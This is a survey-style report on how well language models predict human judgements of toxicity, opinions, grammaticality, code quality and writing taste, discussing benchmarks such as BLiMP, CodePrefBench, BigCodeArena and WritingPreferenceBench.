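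Models sometimes made worse predictions when they reasoned first. Given a comment that called men trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that the comment did not target non-binary people and predicted that 42% of them would find it toxic. The real figure was 89%. The model had applied its own definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

These tests cover only toxicity and safety, but newer models also do fairly well on opinion surveys. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted whether a group's answer would be above or below the national figure about 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit when they repeated the national figure.

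### People who choose to vote

Some of the largest collections of human preferences come from websites where anyone can compare chatbots. The voters on these sites are not a random sample of any population. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's comparison site, reports that the site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also write short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help with real tasks. A model could therefore match the majority preference of these voters but not that of less technical users.

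Voters' standards can change as well. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes between unchanged models, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both replies as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across 14 pairs that voters saw often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024.

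The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so new people joining were not the only cause. The researchers could identify voters only by network address, which several people may share. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Old votes may therefore still reliably indicate which reply people prefer, but not whether they would find either one acceptable today.

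Petrova and colleagues designed HUMAINE partly to avoid self-selected voters. They set quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match census data. But their participants had also signed up for paid online studies, and weighting cannot correct for traits it leaves out, such as education.

### Majorities in different countries

Even a perfectly representative national sample gives only one country's majority. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers with responses to the European Social Survey. The models matched people in Scandinavia and central Europe best, and people in some Balkan and Baltic countries worst. The difference in fit between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the difference between groups on any single social or demographic factor. Part of the pattern may come from how people use rating scales. Claude Opus 4.7 and a Mistral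 model tended to choose the middle of the scale, which brings their answers closer to those from countries where people avoid extreme answers.

Differences within countries are also large. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. Some replies expressed traditional or secular values. For example, a person grieving a loss might get a reply that draws on their faith, or one that says healing takes time. Other replies put individual freedom ahead of economic and physical security, or the reverse.

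In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle, with many people on either side. Almost all of the English answers from 21 models were on the secular and individualist side. Only 41% of people had scores at least as secular and individualist as the lowest model scores. This figure measures how much of the population the models' values cover, not how often the models would pick the majority's reply.

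Writing to a model in the local language is an imperfect way to get a country's majority view. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that this worked better for languages spoken mainly in one country. With Spanish, a model may give the average opinion of many Spanish-speaking countries. That average can hide opposite majorities. If 60% of people in one country favour an option and 40% do in another of the same size, their combined population is evenly split.

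A country's most common answer can also change over time. *ChronoCulture* (2026) includes a survey question on whether people pay too much attention to the environment's future and too little to jobs and the cost of living. The most common answer in France was "agree" in 2010 and "disagree" in 2020, so a model that answers "agree" would match only the 2010 survey.

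## How closely do models match people on grammar?

Linguists study grammar partly by asking people whether sentences sound right, and the answers are called acceptability judgements. Nearly all English speakers accept "The cats annoy Tim" and reject "The cats annoys Tim". These sentences are a minimal pair, which means they differ in a single grammatical feature. Because they have the same meaning and almost the same words, a preference for one is probably about grammar.

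Acceptability is how natural a sentence sounds, while grammaticality is whether it follows the rules of the language. Lappin (2026) notes in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that speakers can report only acceptability, since grammaticality is a theoretical property that nobody observes directly. The two usually coincide, but on some sentences a model that judges by the rules will disagree with most speakers.

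### Comparing probabilities and asking directly

Researchers test models in two ways. The first uses the probability that a model gives to each word in turn:

log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + …

The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "The cats annoy Tim" than to the ungrammatical version. This test works even for base models that cannot answer questions, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often withhold.

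The second way is to ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical, or which of two sentences is better. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the model has to understand the question as well as the grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training, which could fail the test even if it had learned the structure of English perfectly well.

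Reasoning can also lead a model to misjudge grammar. In *Explain-then-Process*, Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The first is correct, because "ever" has to fall within the scope of a word such as "only". Sonnet paraphrased both sentences, judged both grammatical, and picked the second as clearer. The researchers suspect that the paraphrases hid the detail that mattered.

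### Why probability is not grammaticality

A correct sentence can be improbable because it says something unusual. A good model could give the incorrect "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than the correct "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which rated "The moon emerge" as more probable than "The moons emerge".

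They explain this by splitting a sentence's probability into two parts:

P(sentence) ≈ P(message) × P(wording, given the message)

In a good minimal pair, both sentences express the same message, so the message's probability cancels out and the comparison depends on the wording. The Cordelia pair is a bad test because its two sentences express different messages.

The researchers checked this account on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. Among the pairs that people had rated, differences in probability correlated with differences in acceptability. But when they pooled English sentences and ignored the pairing, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models got about 80% of the minimal pairs right.

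Leivada and colleagues, who doubt that models have human-like grammar, object that people can reject a bad sentence without seeing a good one beside it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that their account predicts poor separation between good and bad sentences when they are unpaired, because unpaired sentences have different messages. This reply supports using minimal pairs to test what a model has learned, but it doesn't help someone who wants to check a single sentence in an email and has nothing to compare it with.

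### From graded ratings to BLiMP

Lappin describes an influential study from 2017, in which Lau and colleagues collected ratings of sentences that included clumsy ones made by translating text into another language and back. Probabilities alone predicted the ratings poorly because length and rare words lower them. A score called SLOR corrects for both:

SLOR = (log P_model(S) − log P_unigram(S)) / length of S

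P_unigram is the sentence's probability based only on how common its words are. With such corrections, the best model's scores correlated at 0.53 with people's average ratings.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) became the standard English test. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from every set. The majority agreed with the researchers' label on 96.4% of these pairs, and individual judgements matched the label 88.6% of the time. The researchers had dropped two other sets because the majority disagreed with the labels too often, which raises both figures slightly.

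GPT-2, the best model tested, scored 81.5%. It did better than individual people at matching "themselves" or "herself" to the right noun (99.6% against 97.5%). It did much worse than people on islands, the parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of (70.6% against 84.9%).

### Newer results by language and construction

The most direct recent comparison is *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026), which had 50 to 56 native Romanian speakers, mostly students, choose between two sentences in each pair. The majority matched the researchers' answer on 487 of the 488 pairs that contrasted a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. On average, two participants chose the same sentence 93.1% of the time.

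Two small models trained for Romanian, RoGPT2 and RoBERT, agreed with participants 88% and 90% of the time. Two much larger multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and Salamandra-7B, agreed 80% to 81% of the time. All four were below the highest possible rate of agreement with a random participant, which is about 96% and comes from always picking the sentence the majority preferred. On 5,942 further sentence pairs, the small models' lead narrowed but remained, which suggests that training on the language being tested can matter more than size.

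RoGPT2 and RoBERT scored 96% and 98% on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, but 89% and 86% on binding, the rules about what words like "himself" can refer to. People were also less consistent on binding, though they judged fewer pairs than the models did.

GPT-4o was nearly perfect on many of BLiMP's sets when asked directly about English, so Scheinberg and colleagues kept only the harder ones. A short explanation of the relevant rule raised its accuracy on words like "ever" from 73.3% to 98.7%. Its accuracy improved less on binding and islands. In one comparison, GPT-4o reached 78% on binding and 82% on islands with an explanation, compared with 99% on quantifiers such as "fewer than six".

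### The dispute over simple judgements

Some researchers concluded that models failed at judgements people find easy. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) gave three OpenAI models 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked ten times whether each was grammatical. The models were right 57% of the time. They answered yes 75% of the time, and none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. They also often changed their answers when a question was repeated. The 80 native speakers tested were more consistent and far better at spotting the ungrammatical sentences.

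Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied using the same materials. They paired each sentence with a minimally different one and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another. People also did badly on centre embedding, with 47.1% accuracy. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7.

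The reply also pointed out that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had written free-form answers that the researchers scored. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave four models the two-choice version, the bias towards yes disappeared in three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people. The two older models stayed near chance, so the original finding still holds for those models when researchers ask them directly.

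Some of the intended answers were open to question. The researchers classed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but participants accepted sentences of this type in 43% of their judgements. Most judgements still agreed with the researchers, but the minority was too large to dismiss as careless. On sentences that used "themselves" for one person, one group of participants followed the researchers' rule and another accepted every sentence.

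GPT-4's higher score measures agreement with the researchers' answers, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 matched people better. People scored below chance on centre embedding, so a model with a perfect score there would have disagreed with them more often than not.

### Matching a rule or matching most speakers

*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed seven sentences from another paper by Dentella and colleagues (2024). That paper listed the intended answers and reported that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 got most of them wrong, but it gave no human ratings. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues asked 120 people to rate the sentences from 1 (least grammatical) to 7 (most grammatical). They also asked GPT-4o to rate new sentences with the same structures, first with no assigned role and then as a professional linguist would.

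| Sentence | Intended answer | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | People's mean | GPT-4o | GPT-4o as linguist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs dogs dog dogs. | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 2.08 | 2 | 7 |
| Fish fishermen catch eat worms. | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 2.19 | 3 | 7 |
| The key to the drawers are on the table. | Ungrammatical | Ungrammatical | 4.71 | 2 | 2 |
| The village of the fundamentally flawed ideas have not met the criteria. | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 3.76 | 2 | 2 |
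| More people have been to Russia than I have. | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 4.85 | 5 | 6 |
| The patient the nurse the clinic had hired admitted met Jack. | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 1.44 | 3 | 7 |
| The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack. | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | 1.71 | 5 | 7 |

By the researchers' count, people agreed with the older models on five of the seven sentences and disagreed with the intended answers on six. Both figures count the village sentence as accepted, although its mean rating of 3.76 is below the scale's midpoint of 4. If it counts as rejected, the figures are four and five. A few very high or low ratings can also move a mean, so it may not reflect the majority view. Even so, most of the intended answers did not match what these people thought.

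The fish sentence is grammatical and means that the fish that fishermen catch eat worms, but people rated it as bad. The key sentence is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key", but the nearby "drawers" makes "are" sound natural. A proofreading tool should reject the key sentence, while a model that stands in for ordinary speakers in an experiment should accept it, as the average participant did.

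The intended answers may not all be right by the linguists' own standard, either. The dogs sentence seems to be missing a verb. To match the fish sentence, it would have to be "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". The version that GPT-4o rated, which is about rats, has all five words.

GPT-4o could switch between the two standards. When asked to answer as a linguist, it rated the difficult but correct sentences 7 and matched the intended answers on five of seven. But it also rated its version of the last sentence 7, even though "the nurse" has no verb. People and the researchers both reject that sentence, so the rating was wrong by either standard.

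As models improve, they may match most speakers less closely on sentences that strain human memory. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Lappin cites a 2024 study by Lampinen in which Chinchilla, a large model, outperformed people on almost all nested sentences of this kind when given two worked examples.

### Where agreement falls

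Many sentences are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, and linguists have labels for these marginal cases. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) included them among the 148 phenomena on which they compared ChatGPT with linguists and laypeople in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*. They had ChatGPT rate sentences against a reference, rate them on a 7-point scale, and choose between pairs. They attributed their results partly to the nature of these tasks.

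Models have become better at predicting graded ratings. According to Lappin, the best correlations rose from 0.53 in 2017 to between 0.70 and 0.74 in 2020. In a 2026 study by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.89 with people's. The test sentences and the type of correlation changed between studies, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the 2026 study, the ratings that two open models gave when asked also correlated better with people's (0.84 and 0.88) than the open models' probabilities did (0.72 to 0.79). Asking for ratings is therefore not always a weaker test than using probabilities, at least for models that follow instructions well.

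Performance also drops in languages with less training text, especially on realistic mistakes. For *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) planted 14 kinds of common error in Danish sentences. Ten open models scored between 41 and 74, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Nine of eleven models had scored perfectly on an easier Danish test of subject-verb agreement. Some of the sentences that the models wrongly accepted may sound fine to many Danes, because native speakers often make these errors and no panel of speakers judged the sentences.

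Small models have particular trouble with explicit judgements. On the hard sets used by Scheinberg and colleagues, they trailed large models by 13.0 percentage points. The gap shrank to 5.8 points when they received an explanation of the rule and reasoned step by step. Reasoning without the explanation could lower accuracy. On a Chinese rule that bars two question words from appearing together, GPT-3.5 scored 16.7% this way, far worse than guessing.

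### What models represent internally

A model may hold information about grammar that its probabilities and answers do not fully reveal. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary English sentences and on copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, which contains much subtler errors.

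The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with BLiMP's figures for individual people alongside.

| Construction | People | Probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching "themselves" to its noun | 97.5% | 99% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 90.9% | 83% | 95% |
| Words like "ever" | 88.1% | 71% | 91% |
| Which objects a verb can take | 90.0% | 65% | 85% |
| Islands | 84.9% | 65% | 78% |
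| Leaving out repeated words | 85.0% | 82% | 74% |
| All of BLiMP | 88.6% | 75% | 88% |

The probe did better overall and on most constructions, but not on omitted words. A majority of people agreed with BLiMP's label on 96.4% of the pairs they checked, so a higher score there mostly means closer agreement with speakers. The probe also helped with single sentences. On CoLA, a collection of examples from linguistics publications, it raised the chance that an acceptable sentence outscored an unacceptable one from about 64% to 80%.

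The probes were worse than probabilities at telling plausible sentences, such as one about an actor winning an award, from implausible ones, such as one about an actor winning a battle. This supports the view that the probes respond mainly to grammar. A probe trained only on English beat Gemma-2-9B's probabilities on single sentences in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. But on Dutch minimal pairs, the probabilities were slightly better, at 86% against 84%.

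The advantage depends on the model and the probe. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested 25 models with a simpler probe that uses only the difference between the average grammatical and the average ungrammatical sentence. On minimal pairs, the probe did anywhere from 13.4 percentage points worse to 6.9 points better than probabilities, with generally better results on larger models. Their probes also picked up some differences in plausibility and other non-grammatical qualities, though much less often than differences in grammar.

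## How closely do models match people on simple coding tasks?

Tests can determine whether code works by running it on chosen inputs and checking the output. Votes matter when someone has to choose between two programs that both work.

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. Two models give these answers:

```python
def total(n):
    return sum(range(1, n + 1))

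def total(n):
    return n * (n + 1) // 2
```

For n = 10, both versions return 55. The version with "sum" is easier to read because it does what the request describes. The formula needs explaining, but it takes three arithmetic steps for any n, while the "sum" version needs about a billion additions when n is a billion. A teacher might prefer the readable version, and a developer whose program calls the function constantly might prefer the formula. A model that recommends the formula isn't wrong, even if most developers would pick the "sum" version.

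*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) similarly treats correctness and security as having a verifiable best answer, but not efficiency, complexity or conciseness. A computer can time two programs to find the faster one, but a third could be faster still.

### Where models stand on tests

Current models write short functions correctly almost every time. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the best models solved more than 95% of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. Researchers have since moved on to harder tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models add features to real software projects, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

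The tests themselves can be wrong. After an audit in which five engineers reviewed each suspect task, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the request never mentioned, and others checked so little that incomplete programs passed. The two functions above show how the first problem can arise. For n = −5, the "sum" version returns 0 and the formula returns 10. The programmer didn't mention negative numbers, so a test that required either answer would reject a reasonable program. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so its score doesn't reliably measure how often its programs are correct.

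### Can developers tell which program is better?

People often have to judge code without a reliable set of tests. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how well they judge it, using a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs called CodePrefBench. The researchers determined which program was better by running tests for 660 pairs, counting processor instructions for 352, and using a security scanner for 207. Three developers from a team of 18 then voted on each pair, and each developer spent almost eight minutes per pair on average.

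The paper gives the developers' majority a score of 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for efficiency and 59.7% for security, with half credit whenever the majority was undecided. Removing the half credit separates wrong answers from undecided ones:

| Developers' majority | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better program | 75.5% | 69.6% | 22.7% |
| Undecided | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
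| Chose the worse program | 5.7% | 19.8% | 3.4% |

The majority of developers rarely misjudged correctness, but they picked the slower program in one out of five efficiency pairs. On security, developers mostly saw no difference, but when they chose a side, they were correct about 87% of the time. Their confidence was little help in spotting these problems, since none reported low confidence in any category.

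The best models of 2024 scored 68.9% on correctness, 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security. These scores are out of date, but they show a model can be more accurate than the majority. A judge that always picked the faster program would disagree with the developers on the 19.8% of efficiency pairs where they chose the slower one.

The other 145 pairs have no verified answer, only developers' votes on which program they would use. The researchers began with 309 tasks and kept only those on which the three votes did not conflict, fewer than half. Even on these clearer cases, the best model matched the developers 71.7% of the time.

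Readability is a harder case because people barely agree about it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) reanalysed nine computer science students' ratings of 124 pieces of Java code. The students' alpha was only 0.23, where 0 means chance-level agreement. The alpha was 0.40 when each student was compared with the median of the other eight. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached only 0.17 to 0.19 against the median of all nine, so the students' disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' low scores.

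How researchers use a model may matter more here than which model they use. Two systems that combine several ratings from the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.46 and 0.52, statistically no different from the students. But 124 pieces of code are too few to rank the systems precisely, and professional developers may judge readability differently than students do.

### Comparing programs after running them

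Two programs can look equally good on the page but behave very differently when run. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that runs the code before people vote. A visitor types a request, and two anonymous models each write a program. The site shows the results only when both programs have finished running, so that visitors don't favour the faster model. The visitor can try out each program and edit its code, then vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad.

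The site collected 14,123 conversations in the five months from February 2025, including some from 15 volunteer experts. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run. Each vote records one person's choice, not a majority's. To check the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of the comparisons themselves. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

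Zhuo and colleagues then asked 15 models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with the programs' output, which could include screenshots. They call the models reward models, but all 15 acted as LLM judges, giving a verdict instead of a score. Each model chose between program A, program B and a tie, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The table gives the accuracy of three judges without and with the output.

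| Type of task | Share of requests | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 36.1% | 61.6% → 65.8% | 57.7% → 65.0% | 59.1% → 62.4% |
| Problem solving | 22.8% | 52.2% → 63.1% | 43.8% → 57.5% | 52.0% → 57.9% |
| Games | 16.0% | 58.8% → 68.8% | 57.3% → 65.4% | 58.1% → 66.2% |
| Scientific computing | 13.9% | 57.4% → 63.7% | 53.3% → 63.0% | 52.7% → 59.9% |
| Creative coding | 8.0% | 67.1% → 71.6% | 67.1% → 72.1% | 64.5% → 67.4% |
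| Diagrams | 3.1% | 56.4% → 76.5% | 55.7% → 69.8% | 55.0% → 71.8% |
| All tasks | | 58.7% → 66.2% | 54.6% → 63.8% | 56.7% → 62.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B was the best judge overall when given the programs' output, but its 66.2% agreement with the majority vote was well below the two programmers' agreement with the same kind of vote. Part of that gap may be because the programmers used the running programs, while the model judges saw only text output and initial screenshots.

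When they had the output, all three judges did worst on problem solving, even though it covers algorithms and is the closest of these categories to test-checked functions. This is possibly because two correct solutions often print the same result, so the voter has to choose on style or call a tie. A model may therefore be very good at writing a correct function but poor at predicting which of two correct functions someone will pick.

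### What seeing the program run changed

Seeing the code's output improved the overall accuracy of 13 of the 15 judges. The gain was largest for diagrams, probably because it is hard to tell from the code how a diagram will look, though that category had only about 150 votes. The other two judges, both from the InternVL3 family, became less accurate, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, perhaps because they could not interpret the output.

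These gains are for LLM judges. Zhuo and colleagues did not compare human votes cast before and after running the code, so their data cannot show how many people would have changed their minds. They cite earlier studies in which people who had not run the code often misjudged whether it was correct. In their photo gallery example, both models wrote reasonable-looking code, but only one model's code produced a working, attractive grid of pictures.

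Votes on web pages reflect whether the page works, but appearance probably has a strong influence too. In 72% of 5,557 recorded sessions, people used the running program for 30 seconds or less, which is long enough to notice the design and press a few buttons but not to test the program thoroughly. One user asked for an event-planning site, created a test event, then complained that the page looked boring and asked for emojis and brighter colours.

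The votes also produced a different ranking of models than tests did. The site's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with one based on coding votes in Chatbot Arena, but only 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which tests Python programs automatically. Both figures are rough because each comparison included at most ten models.

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that LLM judges and people favour different things. Users compared two complete analyses of their own data, and three LLM judges then chose between the same analyses in a sample of 500 pairs. People chose the analysis with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average. In their explanations, the judges put more weight on validation and statistical support, so they may have been more careful than the users in some of the cases where they disagreed.

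### What developers want while they work

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on choices between pieces of code that developers made in the middle of a larger job, with about 500 choices in each of three settings. The first two columns count only verdicts that stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options. The last column compares the majority choice of a group of people with the original developer's choice on just 30 examples per setting.

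| Setting | Best judge | Claude Sonnet 4 | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing unfinished code | 68.1% | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Editing code on request | 56.1% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Answering coding questions in a chat | 67.4% | 64.5% | 70.0% |

Judges scored only slightly above chance (50%) on edits, which people also found hard to predict. In chat, the gap between the best judge and the human majority is too small to mean much with 30 examples. The study's two small reward models scored between 46% and 61%.

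In code completion, the judges also gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what it was supposed to do, and less to whether it was clear. In one example, both options counted how many days in a row a share price had been no higher than today's. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the more compact version, but the developer chose the one that spelled out the starting case. In chat, the judges favored longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

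A judge given only one file may have no information about the team's conventions, which could explain part of the difference over clarity. Two developers on different teams could also make opposite choices for good reasons, and this wouldn't show up in data that records only one choice per example.

### Passing the tests and failing review

Maintainers decide which proposed changes a software project accepts. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who had written each one. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that they would reject about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

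Some of these rejections were about style or project standards. Others were about code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else, so the tests had missed real errors.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so even a model that wrote code exactly like this would often be rejected. The AI-written changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, which had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. We therefore can't infer from this result how often maintainers would reject code from current models.

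Knowing that AI wrote the code can also affect a reviewer's decision. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when the code had passed automated checks. This held for all eight types of change in the survey.

But reluctance in a survey doesn't always lead to rejection. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers had accepted 73.5% of the AI-written changes it studied, including many that introduced new warnings from a code checker. Those changes reorganised existing code, which developers may accept more readily than new features.

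Some benchmarks now try to measure what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at the software company Cognition treat correctness as a minimum requirement and ask whether a maintainer would accept the code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with a checklist, written by maintainers, that covers matters such as style and project conventions. The checklist makes a project's preferences explicit, but developers on another project may want something else.

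## How closely do models match people's taste in writing and images?

Suppose two models each write a poem about the old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen. Both poems are grammatical and fit the request, but most readers prefer one. To match the majority, an LLM judge has to predict fairly well what readers enjoy.

The refrigerator poem is one of the requests in WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts with a human preference for each pair. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this benchmark to test whether models can recognise good writing when neither text has obvious errors.

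### What WritingPreferenceBench found

Of the 1,800 pairs, 1,200 are in English and 600 in Chinese. They cover eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and cover letters. Twenty language models each wrote five replies to every request. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the replies because they had serious grammatical errors, made false statements or strayed from the request. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point.

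Four of the seven reward models in the test only give each text a score. On average, they matched the annotators' choice 52.7% of the time, where guessing would match 50%. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%. The other three reward models write out their reasoning before they choose. Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for these models and suggest that judging taste may require reasoning.

| Reward model | Writes out its reasoning | English | Chinese |
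|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8% is one model's score in one language, and the six scores for the reasoning models average about 64.6%. A later test also casts doubt on the 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It reports 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, close to that model's original 56.8%, so a general difference in method probably doesn't explain the 22-point drop. With 59.8% in place of 81.8%, the reasoning models average about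 61%.

The scoring-only average has problems too. It includes AceMath, a model built for mathematics. AceMath's English results also match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and Skywork-Gemma's English score raises the average only to 54.9%. But RM-Mistral, which doesn't reason, did as well in English as a reasoning model twice its size, and 62.6% is far above chance on 1,200 pairs.

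### Are the pairs only about taste?

The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the two texts in each pair as matched for length. The medians are closer, at about 962 and 792, so a few very long texts account for much of the difference. A rule that always picks the longer text might do fairly well, but the researchers don't report how it would score.

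Some of the rejected texts also had faults that have little to do with taste. Rejected Chinese texts scored 1.1 on average, and the scoring guide defines a 1 as "significant issues", such as a rigid template or a reply in the wrong language. Some of these pairs should have been easy to judge, which makes the judges' low scores more surprising.

The study has no human baseline either, since it doesn't report how often the three annotators agreed or how often a fourth would have agreed with the label. If readers in general split 60 to 40 on a typical pair, a judge that always picked the more popular text would match the three annotators' label only about 65% of the time, so a score of 62% would be close to the ceiling. The preferred English texts scored 1.3 points higher on average, which suggests that the annotators saw clear differences. But the researchers selected pairs for that gap, so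 new annotators would probably see a smaller one.

A low ceiling can't explain scores well below 50%, though. OpenAI's o3 matched the label on 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, and random guessing would almost never score that low on so many pairs. It must have had fairly consistent preferences that differed from the annotators'. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%, so they may share a taste in drama that differs from the annotators'. But the percentages suggest that there were only about 23 pairs of English scripts and about 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so the scores for single genres are unreliable.

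### Newer judges on the same pairs

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 263 of the pairs. Its eight judges, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, scored between 51% and 64%. When the judges were given a list of criteria, GPT-5.2 rose from 53% to 57%, while the others' scores stayed level or fell slightly. Stronger models have come out since, but these results give little sign that general progress had solved the problem by mid-2026.

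Part of the problem was that the models' choices depended on the order of the texts. When the researchers swapped the order, Kimi-K2.6 changed its choice on 11% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 46% and GPT-4o-mini on 79%. A model that changes its choice on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, which pulls its score towards 50%.

Excluding pairs where a model's choice changed with the order of the options separates inconsistent models from those whose tastes differ from people's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58% overall but changed its choice on 62% of pairs. On the other 38%, about 100 pairs, it must have matched people roughly 72% of the time. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2 only about 55%, so order alone doesn't explain its low score.

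### Votes on Reddit stories

Judges do better at picking popular stories by amateur writers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers upvote what they like. The model has to pick the story with more upvotes. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and the winner had a clear lead despite being posted later and having less time to collect votes. *LitBench* also balances the pairs so that longer stories win no more often than shorter ones.

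Among models without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge, at 73%. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78%.

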